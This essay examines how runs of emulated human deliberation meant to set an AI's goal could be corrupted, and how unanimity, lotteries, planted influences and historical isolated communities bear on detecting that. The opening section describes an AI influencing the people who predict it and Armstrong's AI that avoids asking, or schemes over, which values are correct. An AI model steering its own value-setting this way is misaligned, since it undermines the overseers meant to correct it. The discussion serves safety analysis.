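Acausal control is influence through someone else's prediction of what you would do. For example, a landlord writing new rules might predict that his tenants would move out if he banned pets, and so allow pets. The tenants have affected the rules without speaking to him, and may not even know he was writing them. Similarly, the emulated people would like to know how the AI will respond before they settle its goal. If they predict this accurately, how it would behave under each possible goal affects which one they choose. Dai came to think this was a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity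 in general.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that the AI cannot control people who don't listen to it. He called this a kind of reverse AI box problem. The usual problem is keeping an AI inside a sealed computer, but here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. Their program should "take no input, and output its result blindly". They also shouldn't run a copy of the AI inside, but Nesov pointed out that they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI there either, so this wasn't an additional problem. Dai called that a good point.

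The precaution conflicts with Christiano's wish that the people be free to simulate the AI, and to watch it reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it. Doing so would let them control its behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. Dai thought they might relax the rule once they understood enough theory to do so safely. But they would judge for themselves whether they understood enough, and a group that had drifted into overconfidence might relax it too early.

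More runs would not dilute this influence, because all the groups would be predicting the same AI. If only one group looked, its answer might stand out, but if they all reasoned that it was safe to look after 600 years, the AI might affect every answer. Sealing off the program doesn't stop people from guessing, because they or their colleagues designed the AI and they may remember roughly how it works.

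A later post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, mentions a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious, but deliberately doesn't state it. Several replies discuss blackmail. One respondent thought the people inside could deal with it by refusing to bargain until they had learned to do it well. Another replied that an AI would be vulnerable unless its designers had planned for blackmail, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an arrangement that reliably prevented it.

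An AI that hosts the runs or looks after their library has more ordinary means of influence, and Armstrong's 2015 paper shows why it might want to use them. He imagines an AI that gives equal probability to two views of what is good, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask someone which view is correct, and it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, count each death as half a point, cause three, and score 1.5. So it avoids asking. If the choice had been between three cakes and one death, it would have been eager to ask, and might have schemed to make sure the answer was "cake".

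Learning ordinary facts doesn't create this incentive. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 50% may become certain either way when she looks outside, but she can't expect looking to raise her estimate. Armstrong considers a similar condition for values. If *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct set of values, then for every action *a* the AI could take,

E[*P*(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = *P*(*C*(*u*)).

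No action may change the probability the AI expects to assign to any set of values. This condition isn't quite enough, because an AI that expected to hear "the harder option is the right one" would still prefer not to find out, even if it had no idea whether the harder option was cakes or deaths. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any particular fact, such as cakes being harder to make.

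He also describes an "indifferent" AI, which gains nothing by preventing or encouraging a change in its values. Such an AI would have no reason of this kind to corrupt the runs, but it might also have little reason to stop someone else from corrupting them.

### How much a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose a question about insects has five possible answers, and only one is right. With probability 0.05, some influence forces every run to give the same wrong answer. Otherwise the runs are independent, and each gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and each of the four wrong answers with probability 0.1.

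If organisers carry out ten runs in each of 10,000 such cases, the influence makes all ten runs agree on a wrong answer in 500 of them. In the other 9,500, all ten runs reach the right answer about 57 times, because 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006. They almost never all make the same mistake by chance. So the organisers see perfect agreement in about 557 cases, and the agreed answer is right in about 57 of those, or 10%.

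In general, the probability that *n* unanimous runs are right is

0.95 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.95 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.95 × 4 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.05).

The first term in the denominator covers honest runs that are all correct, the second covers honest runs that all make the same mistake, and the third covers the influence. The table also gives results for other probabilities of the influence.

| Unanimous runs | Right, if no influence is possible | Right, if the influence has probability 0.001 | Right, if it has probability 0.05 |
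|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 86% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 4% | 0.1% |

If there is a 5% chance that one influence affects every run, confidence in an answer they all agree on is highest with two runs and falls as more are added. If the influence is much rarer, confidence still falls, but only after more runs. Even if its probability is 0.6%, ten agreeing runs are as likely to be wrong as right. The effective number of runs doesn't capture this kind of error, which affects either every run or none.

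Suppose the ten runs split six to four between two answers. Total control would have made all ten agree, so the split rules it out. If each of the five answers was equally likely to be right at the start, the answer with six votes has a 97% chance of being right, compared with 10% if it had received all ten votes.

One dissenting run doesn't make the majority answer safe to trust. If an influence forces each run with a probability of 95% and leaves the rest to deliberate normally, an answer with ten votes out of ten is right 15% of the time, one with nine votes 72% of the time, and one with eight votes 97% of the time. A 6-to-4 split doesn't rule out weaker influences either, because a badly worded question that misleads six runs in ten will often produce that split, with the majority wrong.

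Partial capture is usually detectable because honest runs seldom agree with the captured ones. If the influence reaches nine runs out of ten, the remaining run will give a different answer 90% of the time. If it reaches only eight, at least one of the other two will differ 99% of the time. As with the citrate flask, the organisers still have to investigate any run that differs.

All this depends on the invented 5% figure. A suspicious organiser could always imagine an influence so thorough that it left no trace. *Partners in crime?*, a paper on radical scepticism and theories of a malevolent global conspiracy, argues that such theories are compatible with any evidence, and that a mere logical possibility is not evidence. So the organisers need independent grounds for their estimate, such as how often they have found faults in the emulator, or who had access to it. Someone who assumes that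 total control is likely will reject every unanimous answer, even when it is right.

### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows with several examples that the same effect can occur with any test that has a hidden way of failing. One example is a Roman pot found in Britain, equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests in a row. Further positives lower it towards 50%, because so many in a row suggest that the maker added the element.

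How confidence changes depends on the details of the hidden failure. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would end up at 80%. If the test still worked slightly on contaminated pots, confidence would fall and then climb again towards certainty as results accumulated. Similarly, a very large number of runs might still find the truth if the emulator only weakened people's judgment, but not if it fixed the answer.

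Their second example is a police line-up. From earlier experiments with simulated crimes, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses in those line-ups choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

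They connect this with a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges. In their model, unanimity among that many judges could easily be a sign of biased proceedings, so requiring at least one dissenter makes a false conviction much less likely. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the requirement that sentence wait until the next day, in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

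The closest parallel to a faulty emulator comes from cryptography. Some systems need large prime numbers, and a standard test wrongly accepts a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But all the repetitions use the same program in the same computer memory, and if a cosmic ray flips one particular bit, the program may accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the 2⁻¹²⁸ expected from the repeated tests. More repetitions don't reduce this risk, but memory that detects and corrects its own errors does.

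In a critical post with the same main title, *Too good to be true*, a blogger accepted that the mathematics is interesting but objected to applying it to real line-ups without data from them, and suspected that the result depends heavily on an assumption of independence. A commenter pointed out that witnesses may all agree because of one obvious feature. If there are only two possible culprits and one is blond, a hundred witnesses who saw blond hair should agree without anything having gone wrong. Another commenter disputed the reading of the Talmud, taking the passage to mean that a case should stay open to new evidence.

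Derek Abbott, who worked on the paper, made a similar point in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a University of Adelaide news release. If the suspect had held all the witnesses hostage for a month, we would expect them to agree on who did it. If the question in the example with five answers were so easy that each honest run was right 99% of the time, ten unanimous runs would be right with a probability of about 94%, instead of 10%. That probability can't exceed 95%, however easy the question is, because there is still a 5% chance of the influence.

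Unanimity is a warning only if honest runs would usually disagree, and the organisers can't learn how often honest runs disagree from runs that are all under the same influence. Comparing the runs doesn't reveal complete capture because a fully captured set on a hard question can look exactly like an honest set on an easy one.

Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. For example, organisers might accept an answer that six to nine runs out of ten support, and investigate if all ten do. On the hard question, this rule would flag every case of total control and only 0.6% of honest sets, but on the easy question it would flag 90% of honest sets. The rule works better against accidental influence than against deliberate manipulation, since a manipulator who knows the limit can stay below it.

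### Different emulators, builders and wordings

Suppose three teams build emulators separately, and each emulator has its own 5% chance of a fault that makes all its runs give the same wrong answer, chosen at random from the four. If ten runs divided among the three emulators all agree, the probability that they are right is about 99.8%, compared with 10% for a single emulator with the same 5% risk. If there is also a 1% chance that something affects all three emulators in the same way, the probability falls to about a third. The shared 1% risk therefore matters far more than the separate 5% risks.

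Three teams may use the same brain scans, learn from the same textbooks, or buy a component from the same supplier. Even if they share none of these, they are all emulating human beings, so separate emulators don't protect against arguments that persuade people in general. If all three sets of runs are meant to set the goal of the same AI, separate emulators also don't stop that AI from influencing people who predict it.

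Using several builders also makes deliberate capture harder, because more people would have to take part or keep quiet. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models mathematically how likely a conspiracy among several people is to fail over time. A plot involving every team should be easier to expose than a plot inside one. This protection is weaker if one person at the shared supplier could affect all three emulators, and it doesn't apply to honest mistakes, which nobody has to keep secret.

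Varying the wording works best when organisers give each version to several runs. If runs that start with the lever reach one conclusion and runs that start with the push reach another, the wording is probably responsible. Varying the wording won't reveal an assumption that all the versions share. For example, twenty ways of asking how much an insect's pain counts all assume that insects feel pain. Organisers could ask people with very different views to write the questions, including some who think the original question makes no sense. The versions would differ more, but they might no longer be versions of the same question, and disagreement between runs would be harder to interpret.

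### Choosing runs by lottery

A random draw removes most of the selector's power. If 1% of the runs favour humans alone, the chance that ten runs drawn at random all do so is one in 10²⁰. The draw has to use randomness that the selector can't control. Before anyone reads the runs, the organisers should publish how many there were and which ones the draw picked.

Armstrong suggests something similar for his worlds. He would choose at random among those that pass a modest test, because siren and marketing worlds are rare and are likely to be chosen only when someone picks the highest-scoring world. He also considers searching fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would probably include no marketing worlds, but no good ones either, and he guesses that finding good ones would take at least a trillion. Good deliberations should be much easier to find than good worlds, since each deliberation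 begins with competent people trying to answer the question.

The modest test, which discards runs that seem incoherent before the lottery, can bring the problem back. If the program treats unfamiliar views as incoherent, the lottery will draw only from conventional runs. A fair draw from a million captured runs still gives the reader captured runs, because the lottery protects only the selection of results and can't correct anything that happened earlier.

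### Planting a known influence

The organisers could also test the comparison by secretly planting a known influence in 20 of 100 runs, much as experimenters have planted norms in laboratory groups, and asking the people who compare the results which runs they suspect. If the comparers identify all 20, the organisers can be 95% confident that the comparers would miss fewer than 14% of influences of the same kind and strength. The organisers could then try weaker influences until the comparers begin to miss them. They should also count how many untouched runs the comparers suspect, because comparers who suspected every run would also identify all 20.

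Organisers could plant an argument with a known error in some groups and a sound argument in others. If the groups accept both equally often, their agreement on arguments of that sort is very weak evidence that the arguments are sound. This test is one of the few ways to measure the weakness described in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. It works only for errors that the organisers can recognise, and the most dangerous arguments may contain errors that nobody has found.

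To study complete capture, organisers would have to plant the influence in every run of some sets and in no run of others. Comparers who see only one set at a time might notice suspiciously high agreement, but only if they know how much agreement is normal for that question. Comparers who see both kinds of set can compare the sets' conclusions directly.

To plant an influence, the organisers would have to deceive emulated people and leave the affected runs out of the final result. Whoever plants it also learns which influences the comparers miss, and could use that knowledge to capture the runs that count.

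The untouched sets may also contain influences that nobody planted. If the emulator weakens everyone's doubts, it does so in the runs with a planted influence and in those without one. The comparers might get a perfect score for finding every planted influence while the emulator's fault continued to affect every run.

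## Observation: what isolated communities show

Real people have often split into groups that started with the same beliefs and then made their own decisions, some for a few decades and others for centuries. These groups can be studied now, while nobody can yet plant an influence in emulated people and compare their conclusions. But nobody assigned people to the groups at random or made sure the groups stayed apart, so most differences between them have several possible explanations.

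### Amish churches and new machines

The Amish are a Christian people in North America who descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only adults. They live in church districts of about 30 families (Amish America, *How Are Amish Communities Organized*), and each district has an *Ordnung*, a set of rules for living. No higher body can overrule a district (Petrovich 2017, *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations*). So when someone invents a machine, hundreds of small groups with the same Bible and much the same history each have to decide whether to allow it.

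Their rulings range from banning all motors, among some Swiss Amish, to allowing smartphones. According to Elizabethtown College, women in one group may use only foot-powered sewing machines, while women in another may run theirs on batteries. Districts that accept one another's preachers form larger groups called affiliations. Petrovich distinguishes six main affiliations, which also differ in whom they shun for leaving.

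| Affiliation | Typical rulings on technology | Whom members shun for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Swartzentruber | No motors in the fields; hired drivers only in emergencies | Anyone who leaves the group |
| Kenton | No pressurized lanterns; no travelling to work by car | Anyone who joins a church they consider too permissive |
| Andy Weaver | Rarely generators, milking machines or mobile phones | Anyone who joins a non-Amish or New New Order church |
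| Old Order mainstream | From no generators to smartphones | In most districts, nobody who joins another plain Anabaptist church |
| New Order traditional | In some districts, tractors and public electricity, but not mobile phones | Rarely anyone who joins another Anabaptist church |
| New New Order | Tractors, public electricity, computers and smartphones | Rarely anyone who joins another church |

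Communities can have similar rules for different reasons. The Swartzentruber Amish believe that giving up technology brings them closer to God, while the Andy Weaver Amish keep technology to a minimum without believing this. Both might reject a milking machine today, but they could easily disagree about the next invention, so someone who compared only their rulings would overestimate how much they agree.

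Counting the different answers is also hard. A 2013 book by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt counts more than forty affiliations where Petrovich counts six. The book separates groups by local history and customs, among other things, while Petrovich relies mainly on which churches accept one another. For example, buggies in LaGrange County, Indiana, look slightly different from those in Holmes County, Ohio, but the churches there accept the difference. The Swartzentruber Amish forbid a storm front on a buggy, and would probably refuse to unite with a church that allowed one. An outsider can't tell from the buggies which difference matters. Organisers who sort a hundred conclusions into clusters could likewise find six clusters or forty, depending on which differences they use to separate them.

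### How the Amish divided

Several Amish schisms began with technology. In the late nineteenth century some families in Pennsylvania broke away to return to the dress and habits of fifty years earlier. In 1909 the Swiss Amish of Allen County, Indiana, divided over steam engines and grain binders. Other schisms had little to do with machines. The Andy Weaver group formed in 1955 in a dispute about how strictly to shun people who left, and the New Order emerged in the 1960s from disagreements about Sunday school, youth meetings and whether all members should greet each other with a holy kiss.

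Large differences don't always lead to a schism. The Amish of Holmes County split into several affiliations over a century, while the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana stayed united. Yet *Elkhart-LaGrange Amish affiliation* notes that rules there vary considerably between neighbouring districts. Swartzentruber factions shun people who move between them, even though the factions are alike in almost every other way. Two runs that denounce each other may therefore have reached nearly the same conclusion.

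Drift is only one explanation for this variety. People often separated because they already disagreed, so some differences between affiliations existed before the split. Bishop Sam Yoder and his followers, for instance, left the other churches of Holmes County partly to hold back technological change, and their descendants are now the Swartzentruber Amish. Organisers who assign emulated people to runs at random would avoid this problem. Local work may matter too, since a district of dairy farmers has more reason to want milking machines than a district of carpenters.

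The districts are not isolated either. Preachers visit other districts, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* describes a newspaper that printed letters from Amish communities all over North America. About sixty districts in various settlements allow tractors for field work but do not form an affiliation. They may have reached that ruling separately under similar pressures, or some may have heard how well it worked elsewhere.

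The most impressive agreement among Amish districts is that none lets its members own cars, but this is partly because a district that allows them is no longer counted as Amish. The Beachy Amish, who split off in 1927, soon adopted cars, and Petrovich treats car ownership as the clearest line between the Amish and everyone else. Organisers of parallel deliberations would create the same kind of unanimity if they discarded unconventional runs as incoherent.

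The Hutterites, who also descend from the Anabaptists, farm with large modern machinery and own nearly everything in common, whereas Amish families own their farms and many do without tractors. Both groups read the same New Testament, so the contrast shows the range of practices that one text can support. It doesn't show how far one community would drift from a single starting point, because the two groups had different founders and have been separate for centuries.

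### Moriori and Māori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 767 km from mainland New Zealand, were much more isolated. Davis and Solomon report in the online encyclopedia Te Ara that Moriori share the Polynesian ancestry of the Māori. Moriori had no known contact with Europeans until 1791. The length of their separation is uncertain. The historical account in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* dates their arrival to between 1000 and 1400, while Davis and Solomon give about 1500.

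According to Moriori tradition, fighting broke out on the islands after a second group of settlers arrived. A chief named Nunuku stopped it, forbade killing and the eating of human flesh, and cursed anyone who disobeyed. The broadcaster RNZ describes how fathers later took their sons to a sacred altar, handed them the old weapons, explained what they were for, and had them put the weapons back. Māori tribes on the mainland, who had the same ancestors, continued to fight wars, so the two peoples had reached opposite conclusions about whether war was ever permissible.

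The environment may explain some of this. The kūmara (sweet potato) that Māori grew did not grow on the Chathams, and a population that peaked at about 2,000 lived largely on seals, fish and birds. Wars would have badly harmed so small a population, and there may have been less worth capturing. Moriori also chose their chiefs for skill at tasks such as fishing, so a young man had less reason to seek power through inheritance or conquest.

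But the settlers fought one another in the same environment before Nunuku intervened. If he had died in that battle, someone else might have made peace a generation later, or the feud might have continued. Lenski could compare twelve flasks of bacteria, but there was only one Chatham Islands, and a single pair of societies can't show how often people in that environment would have given up war.

Even if Nunuku's law depended on one man's intervention, it would not clearly be drift, because the settlers might have accepted his reasons from the start. According to tradition, before Moe set out as leader of the second group, his grandfather told him to stop killing. But Davis and Solomon say that 24 generations then lived under the law, so the people who preserved this story had long approved of the law and would have had good reason to remember ancestors who agreed with them.

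In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived on a European ship. Moriori fed them and nursed the weak, but the Māori soon began to take over the land. About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men argued that they outnumbered the invaders and should fight, while the elders argued that the law was a sacred covenant. The elders prevailed. The invaders killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the survivors. By 1862, after slavery, despair and introduced diseases, only 101 Moriori remained.

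This matters for any conclusion a closed group reaches about how to treat others. Nunuku's law kept the peace among people who all accepted it, and for centuries nobody could test it on people who did not. Emulated people might similarly recommend complete openness after a thousand years in which nobody abused it. If the organisers want to use the recommendation outside the group, they should also ask how it would work among people who reject it.

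### Canoes that had to float

Knowing how quickly a group's habits change when nothing depends on them would help distinguish drift from selection. Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), looked for such a baseline in Polynesian canoes. One people began to settle the region about 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants built canoes on islands that were often far apart. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain remarked that a very badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. The look of a figurehead has much less effect on whether a boat sinks.

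Rogers and Ehrlich used published descriptions of traditional canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji to record which of 134 features each group's canoes had. They classified 96 features as functional, such as how builders attached the outrigger (the float at the side), and 38 as symbolic, such as painted paddles and shell inlay. They calculated the distance between each pair of island groups by dividing the number of features that only one group had by the number that at least one had. If two groups had ten symbolic features between them and shared four, the distance would be 6/10, or 0.6.

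The island groups' canoes were more alike in functional features than in symbolic ones. Each group appears in ten of the 55 pairs compared, so one unusual canoe tradition can affect ten of the distances between groups. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore tested the difference by shuffling the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times. A difference at least as large appeared in 56 of the shuffles, or about one in 180. This is good evidence, though far weaker than the chance of about one in 76 million implied by a simple test that treated the pairs as independent.

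Rogers and Ehrlich concluded that the sea had probably slowed the change in functional features by eliminating bad designs. Computer models suggest that perhaps half the people on some long voyages died. However, Rogers and Ehrlich had predicted only that the two rates would differ. They would also have counted faster change in functional features as a sign of selection, since different seas might have favoured different boats. Later work gives some support to the finding that functional features change more slowly. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) reports, from comparative studies, that traits tied to the physical environment change more slowly than traits tied to social structure.

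People may also have produced both rates on purpose. Builders would keep a hull that worked, and islanders may have changed their decorations to look different from their neighbours, so rapid change is not necessarily drift. Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, note that selection is hard to separate from biases in what people choose to copy. The islands also weren't completely isolated. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, found signs of migration and exchange in the canoe designs.

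The method could still be useful for emulated deliberations. Besides asking each run about insects, organisers could record practices that have to work, such as how people repair their tools, and habits with few practical consequences, such as their slang. If opinions on insects vary across runs as widely as slang, accident or fashion may be responsible. If they vary as little as repair methods, something is probably keeping them similar. That could still be a prejudice, because a mistaken view about insects doesn't fail visibly as a bad repair does.

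### Kibbutzim under a shared shock

A kibbutz is a voluntary Israeli community whose members traditionally received equal shares of its income, whatever their ability or effort. A financial crisis in the 1980s left many kibbutzim deep in debt. According to Stanford Magazine, many later gave up full equality for something closer to capitalism with taxes, and one of them, Kibbutz Negba, went 15 years without a new member.

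The crisis affected some kibbutzim much more than others, which allowed the economist Ran Abramitzky to study why they responded differently. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), he found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. Wealth helped keep them, because it made staying more valuable, and wealthier kibbutzim maintained more equality. Stronger ideology also helped. In a summary that Pollock quotes in *Kibbutz Research*, Abramitzky says that a kibbutz's size did not affect how likely it was to abandon equal sharing.

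If the crisis had hit every kibbutz equally hard, and all had been equally wealthy and committed, they might all have given up equal sharing at the same time. An observer unaware of the debts could have concluded that they had independently discovered a flaw in socialism. Because the damage was uneven, observers could see the effect of the shared shock.

Organisers could use this by varying an influence they suspect. Suppose they worry that the emulator makes people too agreeable. They could run twenty deliberations at each of five settings, from slightly suspicious to very trusting. If 30% of the runs at one end favour a plan and 90% do at the other, the setting explains much of the agreement. The method needs only runs with different amounts of the influence, not a run free of it. It won't detect an influence that already has its full effect at the lowest setting.

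The kibbutz evidence also has other possible explanations. A community that borrowed little before the crisis might have had cautious members, and their caution could also have made it slow to change its pay. A group's policy can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose seven of twelve people support equal pay and five oppose it. If three supporters leave, the majority opposes it. Organisers who let emulated people leave a run should record who leaves and what they believed.

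But the crisis did move many members' economic views to the right. Debt relief later restored their trust in the leadership but did not reverse this shift, and market-based wages moved their views further right. By then, members might sincerely have said that unequal pay was fairer. They may have learned something about incentives that the founders would have accepted, or they may have adjusted their values to a policy they first adopted because they needed money.

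### Seven morals in sixty societies

Societies that disagree about war and wages still seem to share many moral views. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour in *Is It Good to Cooperate*. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, and looked in them for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad.

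They found 962 such judgments, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk indicated respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with recorded approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
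| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The figure for dividing resources is low because the archive contained no suitable remark about it for 51 societies, which does not mean that they objected to it. Curry and colleagues generally found more of the seven values in societies that had more paragraphs. They were also strict about fairness, excluding general praise of sharing, but were generous in other respects, counting a mere mention of "property rights" as approval.

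A later computer analysis of texts from the same archive again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. The people who wrote those texts may have noticed the morals they expected to find. Other evidence suggests that the emphasis on particular values varies with circumstances. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust and universalist moral values were more prominent in societies with more trade and money.

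Agreement on a list of values can hide disagreement about what to do. In the archive, some societies seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. Some demanded revenge, while others thought solidarity more important. Similarly, a hundred runs might all end in agreement that insects and people both matter, yet half might result in a ban on a pesticide and the other half in a requirement to use it.

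We would also expect this agreement on the seven values if they mainly help groups survive. A society that despised loyalty, courage and respect for property would have struggled to defend itself or store food. One of the seven, returning favours and injuries, includes revenge, and an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a victim's relatives legitimate. Many people who now think this was wrong would say it was widely accepted because it was useful where there were no police.

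In a published comment on the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. He has utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists reject deference to superiors. These exceptions suggest that people who examine common moral views for a long time may give some up, so the agreement of 60 societies on everyday morals doesn't tell us where a thousand years of emulated deliberation would lead.

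### Galton's problem

Sixty societies provide fewer than sixty independent pieces of evidence. In the nineteenth century the scientist Francis Galton pointed out that customs with a common source are copies of one original, as *Parasites and politics* (2018) explains. Societies also borrow customs from their neighbours. If the average correlation between societies were 0.1, sixty of them would estimate an average about as precisely as nine independent ones.

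Galton's problem can create patterns that look like cause and effect. *From Text to Thought* (2021) gives the example of Italy and Spain, which many studies treat as independent although 80% of their vocabulary overlaps. It also describes a well-known finding that countries with more infectious disease are more politically conservative. Some researchers attribute this to disgust, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for shared language families and regions.

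One remedy is to choose societies that are far apart and not closely related. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed for this purpose, but acknowledged that it did not fully solve the problem. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (2021) reports that another widely used sample of distant societies still contains substantial similarities of this kind, and recommends using a family tree of cultures instead.

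Researchers often build such a tree from languages, since closely related languages usually have a recent common ancestor. They use the tree to count how many times customs changed, rather than how many islands have them. Suppose eight of sixteen islands have powerful priests and forbid revenge, while the other eight have neither custom. If the tree shows that the first eight were all settled from one island that already had both customs, each custom may have appeared only once, and the link between them could be a coincidence. The case for a connection is much stronger if the two customs appeared together on four separate branches.

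In practice, researchers estimate how likely a change is along each branch instead of assuming the smallest number of changes. As *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* (2020) explains, researchers use the tree to estimate how similar societies should be because of shared ancestry, and to help find changes that occurred independently.

A tree of languages may be a poor guide to how a moral belief spread if customs spread between its branches. Macdonald and colleagues examined Austronesian-speaking peoples, whose ancestors spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. Social organisation and ways of getting food followed ancestry more closely than religion did, but ancestry did not determine the pattern in any area of culture they studied.

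A universal value poses a different difficulty, because there are no changes to count. If all societies praise loyalty to family, they may have inherited this from very distant ancestors, or many may have arrived at it separately. Its survival for so long in such different places suggests that something keeps leading people back to it, but that could be human biology, which all societies share.

Emulated deliberations have an advantage here because their organisers can know exactly which groups share a history and when they split. Suppose the organisers let five groups deliberate for fifty years, then make twenty copies of each, for a hundred runs. If all hundred still hold a view that the five groups had settled on by year 50, it was discovered separately at most five times, though there is also evidence that it lasts. If the copies reach a new view after year 50, it could have up to a hundred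 separate origins, though their shared early history may have made them more likely to reach it.

### Who founded the groups and who left records

The founders of isolated communities are rarely typical of the people they leave. According to Moriori tradition, the first people to flee to the Chathams by canoe were escaping a war. The founders of kibbutzim wanted to share their income, and many kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods. If such a community differs from its neighbours a century later, part of the difference may have come with the first members. Organisers of emulated runs can choose the founders and record their opinions on the first day, although people who volunteer for emulation might be unusual too.

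Failed groups are also missing from the evidence. In the Moriori account, one of the two canoes that fled the war lost its captain and most of its crew at sea, so nobody can compare what they would have decided. The archive that Curry and colleagues used includes only societies with at least 1,200 pages of good information and an anthropologist who lived there for more than a year, so a society that collapsed early could not qualify.

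Such losses can create a false appearance of consensus. Suppose 50 of 100 communities renounce all violence and the other 50 do not. If conquerors destroy 45 of the peaceful communities and five of the others, a later observer will find 45 that accept violence and five that reject it. The destruction alone would produce this 90% majority, without anyone changing their mind. Organisers should therefore publish the last known views of runs that broke down or ended early, as well as the conclusions of those that finished.

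Survivors may not get to tell their own story. In 1916 and again in 1946, a journal for New Zealand schoolchildren published the claim that Moriori were an inferior race whom Māori had driven out of the mainland. Whoever writes the summary of a run could similarly misrepresent an emulated group that lost a dispute.

There is also no agreed way to check which group was right about a moral question. When the Native Land Court decided who owned the Chathams in 1870, it could choose between the Moriori and Māori claims only by adopting a standard that one side rejected. Moriori based their claim on long occupation and their law of peace, and their customs did not recognise conquest as a source of rights to land. The court gave particular weight to conquest before 1840 if the conquerors had then occupied the land, and it awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori.

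## Experiments with separate human groups

Experiments can avoid several of the problems that make Amish districts and Polynesian islands hard to interpret. Researchers can assign people to groups at random, give every group the same task, keep the groups apart, and sometimes check the answers against the truth. But volunteers will usually give only a few hours, so the tasks are small.

### Judging a light in a dark room

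A small, still light in a completely dark room seems to move, because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif used this illusion to study how people judge without a standard. He told participants that the light would move and asked how far it went. Nineteen people each gave 100 estimates alone. Each settled on their own range, and their median estimates ran from about a third of an inch to nearly ten inches.

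Sherif then formed eight pairs and eight groups of three, whose members called out their estimates in the dark. In half of the groups, the members first judged alone. One pair's medians were 6.8 inches apart when they judged alone, but only 0.3 inches apart by their third session together. The other groups met first and separated later. In the four pairs among them, the two members' medians were never more than 0.4 inches apart while they were together, and at most 0.73 inches apart when each judged alone afterwards. Each group had developed its own norm, and its members mostly kept to it when judging alone. Only about a quarter of the participants thought that the others had influenced them.

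So groups can settle on different answers without a manipulator and without their members noticing. But comparing these groups would have shown only that they disagreed about the distance, not that they were all wrong to think the light moved. They shared that error because they all had human eyes and Sherif had told them all to expect movement.

One group of three came close to the truth in their first session, when the most common estimate for all three was zero. The session seems to have centred on one man, who had put his finger between his eye and the light and noticed that the light did not cross it. Before the next session, Sherif told the group to keep still. The most common estimate rose to four inches for all three, and stayed there even when they judged alone. An organiser might have dismissed this group's first session as an outlier, although it was the most accurate. An organiser's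 rules can also prevent the one test that would expose a shared error, as the instruction to keep still prevented the finger test.

A few words of instruction could also produce agreement. Sherif told ten students in Ankara that the light would move to the right and ten others that it would move to the left. Of their 1,000 judgments, 837 fell within the quarter of the circle around the suggested direction. He also tested 17 people in the United States twice, reversing the suggested direction the second time. The share of judgments matching his suggestion fell from 87% to 65%, perhaps because some people kept seeing the movement they had first expected. If every run starts with a leading question, rewording it halfway through may not fully undo its effect.

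### How long a planted norm lasts

Sherif went on to plant norms, which is capture on a very small scale. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937) describes seven pairs in which one member secretly worked with him and gave estimates around a norm he had assigned.

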